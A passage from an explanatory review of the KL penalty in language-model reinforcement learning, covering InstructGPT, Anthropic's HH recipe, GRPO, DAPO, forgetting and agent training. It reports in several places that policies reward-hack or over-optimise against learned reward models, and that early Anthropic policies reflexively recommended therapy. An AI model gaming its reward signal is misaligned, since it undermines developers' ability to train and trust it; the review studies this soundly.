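| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Varied policy | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Narrow policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.22 |

The varied policy closely resembles the filtered model and is right 93% of the time. The narrow policy gives one particular answer 88% of the time and is right 98% of the time. It is 5 points more accurate but diverges by 0.78 nats more, so it has the higher penalised reward when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β to get closer to the filtered model can therefore favour a policy that resembles it much less.

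Dymetman cites evidence that training on right-or-wrong rewards can reduce the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts, sometimes to below the reference model's level. If the checker is accurate, the target π* can't cause this loss on the training problems, because it gives correct answers to each problem at least as much total probability as the reference model does, so the chance of success in any number of attempts can't fall. The loss must come from the approximation to π*, from training with no penalty, or from poor generalisation to new problems. GX-Chen and colleagues' account applies better to a different loss, in which a policy still succeeds but always in the same way.

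Measurements in *ARMOR* (2026) also point to the approximation. A larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL, the divergence from the reference that training penalises, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. Policies with a low reverse KL still left out some of what the reference could produce.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to Korbak and colleagues' starting point and attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty can only counteract. The paper divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy gives it, so common outcomes earn less. The penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference. *SAGE* (2026) instead keeps the penalty and reshapes the reference distribution so that rare but correct solutions start with a higher probability.

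These proposals differ partly over whether the reference model's proportions should be preserved. In the Bayesian reading, the proportions are information, and the filtered model is ideal because it preserves them. GX-Chen and colleagues treat them as a bias to remove when the answers are equally good. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the choice depends on the starting model. In its analysis of path-finding, the penalty preserved variety but reduced training accuracy to some extent. This helped generalisation when the starting model was already capable, but could hold back learning when it was weak.

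## What later training recipes did with the penalty

By 2022, developers were using RLHF to train general assistants, and their papers often give the reference model, the penalty coefficient and a reason for each choice. These recipes are observational evidence about the penalty's original purposes. If a developer weakens the penalty and the text stays fluent, the penalty was probably not what kept it fluent. This inference is weak, because a new recipe usually changes the model, the data, the reward and the algorithm along with the coefficient. Developers also tend to publish what worked, so failed runs are missing from the record. They tend to copy one another too, so several papers with the same setting may reflect a single decision.

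### InstructGPT's second anchor

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty. They applied the penalty to every token, with β = 0.02, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

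The policy followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by adding a second term to the objective:

penalised reward + γ·(average of log π(x) over pretraining texts)

The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict the kind of text that GPT-3 learned from. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for each text the policy wrote. The table shows scores for the largest models, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

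| Test | GPT-3 | KL penalty only | KL penalty and pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

They also tried strengthening the penalty instead of adding the new term, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and measuring the divergence from the original GPT-3. At β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the reward dropped significantly and the scores on the two reading tests still did not fully recover.

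A likely reason is that the two terms cover different texts. The KL penalty averages over answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly penalise changes in how the model handles a reading test. The pretraining term averages over the pretraining data and equals, up to a constant, a forward KL divergence from that data. Jaques and colleagues had used the penalty to preserve what a network had learned, but their melody generator had only one task, which the penalty covered. A general assistant also has to keep abilities that its training prompts seldom use.

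Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with the pretraining term at different values of β and asked people to rate them. The ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Few other experiments use human judges to test the penalty so directly in ordinary RLHF. The result is still compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like early stopping, since the policy trained without the penalty might have earned better ratings earlier in its training.

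### Smaller coefficients and better reward models

Anthropic used a much weaker penalty in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) penalized divergence from the initial policy with β set to 0.001, and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward lead of 0.1 raises a text's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to only 52.5%. InstructGPT's rewards were on the same scale, but at its β of 0.02, a divergence of 100 nats would subtract 2 points, enough to cancel the lead of a text with an 88% predicted chance of being preferred.

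Policies could still over-optimise against Anthropic's reward models. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the unused model scored the policies lower than the other did, a sign of over-optimisation. Larger reward models were more robust. Many early policies also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

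Their main remedy was to collect new comparisons from their best policies and retrain the reward model. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowd workers preferred the policy trained with some of these newer comparisons. New data therefore served part of the purpose for which OpenAI had used the penalty.

Bai and colleagues also suggested why reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues could not explain. A small change to the initial policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Bai and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that most of RLHF makes only small changes to the policy, so a penalty would have little to correct.

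Other recipes fit the idea that training with a better reward model needs a weaker penalty, though the evidence is modest. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed β of 0.05. Lowering it to 0.0325 helped with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) used β = 0.04 and a pretraining term like InstructGPT's. Unlike OpenAI, the Qwen developers found that the penalty was enough to prevent losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not on code or mathematics. They limited this finding to their particular reward model.

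### From the reward to the loss

The penalty changed form when developers began training models on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards. DeepSeek also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the penalty would not complicate this comparison.

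*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives another reason for the move. A penalty in the reward adds up over the tokens, so it may discourage long answers, and DeepSeek wanted the model to work through problems at length. At β = 0.001 and 0.1 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution would lose 1 point, the entire reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

In the same paper, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, with β = 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy, because the policy could move far from any fixed reference over a long run. As in Rawlik and colleagues' method, penalizing distance from a moving reference slows the policy's change without limiting how far it eventually goes.

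Moving the penalty into the loss also changes how it affects the policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the gradients, the directions in which each version pushes the network. Let k be the estimated divergence for a sampled text. Changing the policy changes the average of k in two ways, by altering k for a given text and by altering how often the policy writes that text:

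∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term of the gradient, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. For the ordinary log-ratio, k = log(π/π₀), the first term averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Putting the log-ratio in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise and, on average, no penalty.

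GRPO uses another estimate for each token, which researchers call k₃:

k₃ = π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π)

This estimate also averages to the KL divergence, but it is never negative and usually varies less. In the earlier two-word example, the reference gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The estimate is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no", and the average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is again 0.37 nats.

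When k₃ is in the loss, however, its gradient for each token is that of the forward KL divergence, so GRPO's penalty estimates the reverse KL but has the gradient of the forward KL. In the example, it pulls the logits back towards the reference about twice as hard as the reverse KL would. If the policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.99, it would pull about 11 times as hard, which makes it much harder for the policy to lose a word.

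Shah and colleagues tested the versions by training two models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting k₃ in the reward made runs collapse partly or completely. The other two combinations were stable. These are average accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and on three subjects outside the training data:

| Penalty | β | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
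|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | 0.05 | 64.0% | 50.8% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
| Log-ratio in the reward | 0.1 | 61.4% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 51.7% |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.05 | 61.3% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.1 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 28.6% | 42.5% |

Shah and colleagues recommend putting the log-ratio in the reward because its gradient is correct and it scored higher than k₃ in the loss at each β. But its scores at β = 0.1 are close to those of k₃ in the loss at β = 0.05. Both did better at lower β, so much of the gap may arise because k₃ in the loss restrains the policy more at the same β. The results for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fit this explanation less well.

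### When a program checks the answer

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compares training on an exact check of the answer with training on a learned reward model. The task is to combine N whole numbers with arithmetic to reach a target K. With no KL penalty, training on the exact check kept improving the policy. Training on the reward model helped for about 2,500 steps, but performance then fell below its starting level because the policy wrote answers unlike any the reward model had seen. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem, because a strong one prevented learning and a weak one allowed the decline.

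An accurate checker's scores remain correct on unfamiliar texts, so the trust-region rationale largely disappears. But the checker has to be reliable. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses mathematics problems rewritten to have whole-number answers, because programs make mistakes when they compare formulas.

DAPO removed the KL penalty altogether. The paper argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. This argument is incomplete, since a policy can also get worse as it moves away. A better justification is that DAPO used a rule instead of a reward model to compute the reward, specifically to avoid reward hacking.

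DAPO, which removed the penalty, reached 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for its developers' plain GRPO run. The developers attributed the gain to other changes and did not measure the effect of removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) then dropped the penalty, citing DAPO, so its choice was not independent of DAPO's. *Logic-RL* (2025), however, used rule-based rewards and kept a KL term in the loss.

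In many cases, removing the penalty may have changed little. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that β = 0 performed about as well as β = 0.001 on models with 150 million parameters. With either value, the policy converged on a single answer format from its pretraining data. Only a higher coefficient prevented this. A recipe that lowers β from 0.001 to zero is therefore weak evidence against a penalty large enough to affect the policy.

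Fluency and variety are still reasons to use the penalty, because a program that checks only the final answer doesn't measure how the policy reached it. R1-Zero was trained with a small KL penalty, but its reasoning was still hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

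The DAPO developers found that answers to the same question became nearly identical in their first runs. They traced part of this to PPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. They raised the upper limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room to rise, and the policy's entropy increased.

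DeepSeek still used reward models for general questions, where no program can check the answer. Although the recipe included a KL penalty, DeepSeek used these models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

### Forgetting

A policy can also lose old abilities while it learns a new task, even if the reward is perfect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robotics task. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, kept much more of their earlier ability.

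To find out why, they built a small test in which a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many policies were perfect. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. The trained network's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

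Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's own answers. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which solution the model learns, not on the algorithm. The same relationship explained 71% of the variation in the language models, but the researchers do not yet know the mechanism behind it.

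They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the policy learning from its own samples. Each update reweights answers the policy already gives, so training tends to find a solution close to the starting policy. They prove that this process, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, ends at the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always answer correctly. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks.

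The results therefore give a reason to stay near the starting model even if the reward has no errors, but they also suggest that reinforcement learning stays somewhat close to it without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether adding a penalty would reduce forgetting further. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, a very strong penalty did not restore the lost test scores. Both findings could be true if the policy remained some distance from GPT-3 despite the high β, or if divergence on customers' prompts predicts forgetting less well than divergence on narrow tasks does.

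The best predictor was forward KL, averaged over the starting model's answers, although reverse KL was almost as good at 93%. GRPO follows the gradient of forward KL when k₃ is in the loss, so its form of the penalty may suit this purpose better than its developers intended.

### Exploration

Staying near the starting model can also prevent a policy from learning something new. Despite the title of their paper, *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) keep the penalty but weaken it where the reference model is uncertain. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer numbers. Whether an answer was right depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process an extra digit but often treated the number as if it were shorter. The ordinary penalty discourages the policy from correcting this habit,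 because the correct token is unlikely under the reference model.

One version of the penalty multiplies its value at each token by a power of the reference model's certainty, which is 1 when the model puts all probability on one token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. In a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits, certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If certainty elsewhere was close to 1, an exponent of 10 would reduce the penalty at critical tokens to about a quarter of its unweighted size.

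On eight-digit sums, the modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level. The experiment used an 85-million-parameter model and did not include a run without a penalty, so it is unclear whether either version was better than no penalty. The method wouldn't help where the reference model is confident but wrong.

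### Agents in 2026

By 2026, developers were training models to use tools over many turns, and several dropped the penalty for this work. The RLHF Book's lecture on regularisation lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi's K2 and K3 recipes, which have no reference model. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps learning while other copies of it are still working on long tasks.

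The lecture also gives a result from *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe for agents that use the command line. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers set β to zero. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training was stable on tasks with fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten.

Lambert attributes such problems mainly to a mismatch between the policy that generated the training data and the policy being updated. Copies of the model working on long tasks can be out of date, and the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Recent methods therefore limit divergence from the policy that generated the data, which is closer to PPO's per-update limit than to the original KL penalty.

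A penalty toward a reference model can still help when training data is out of date. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous experiments, training was unstable without a penalty, but either of the penalty's two stable versions prevented the instability at β = 0.005. Their tasks were mathematics and number puzzles, which did not involve the long tool-using conversations that made training unstable in *Tmax*.

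Two other 2026 papers test penalties measured from the policy that generated the data. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing such a penalty from GRPO made training collapse when the reward came only at the end. The models were trained from scratch, so there was no pretrained behaviour to preserve. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* reports that an ordinary KL penalty of this kind did worse in all six experiments than a method that adjusts the restraint on each token to the size of its estimated advantage. The advantage is how much better or worse than expected the outcome was.
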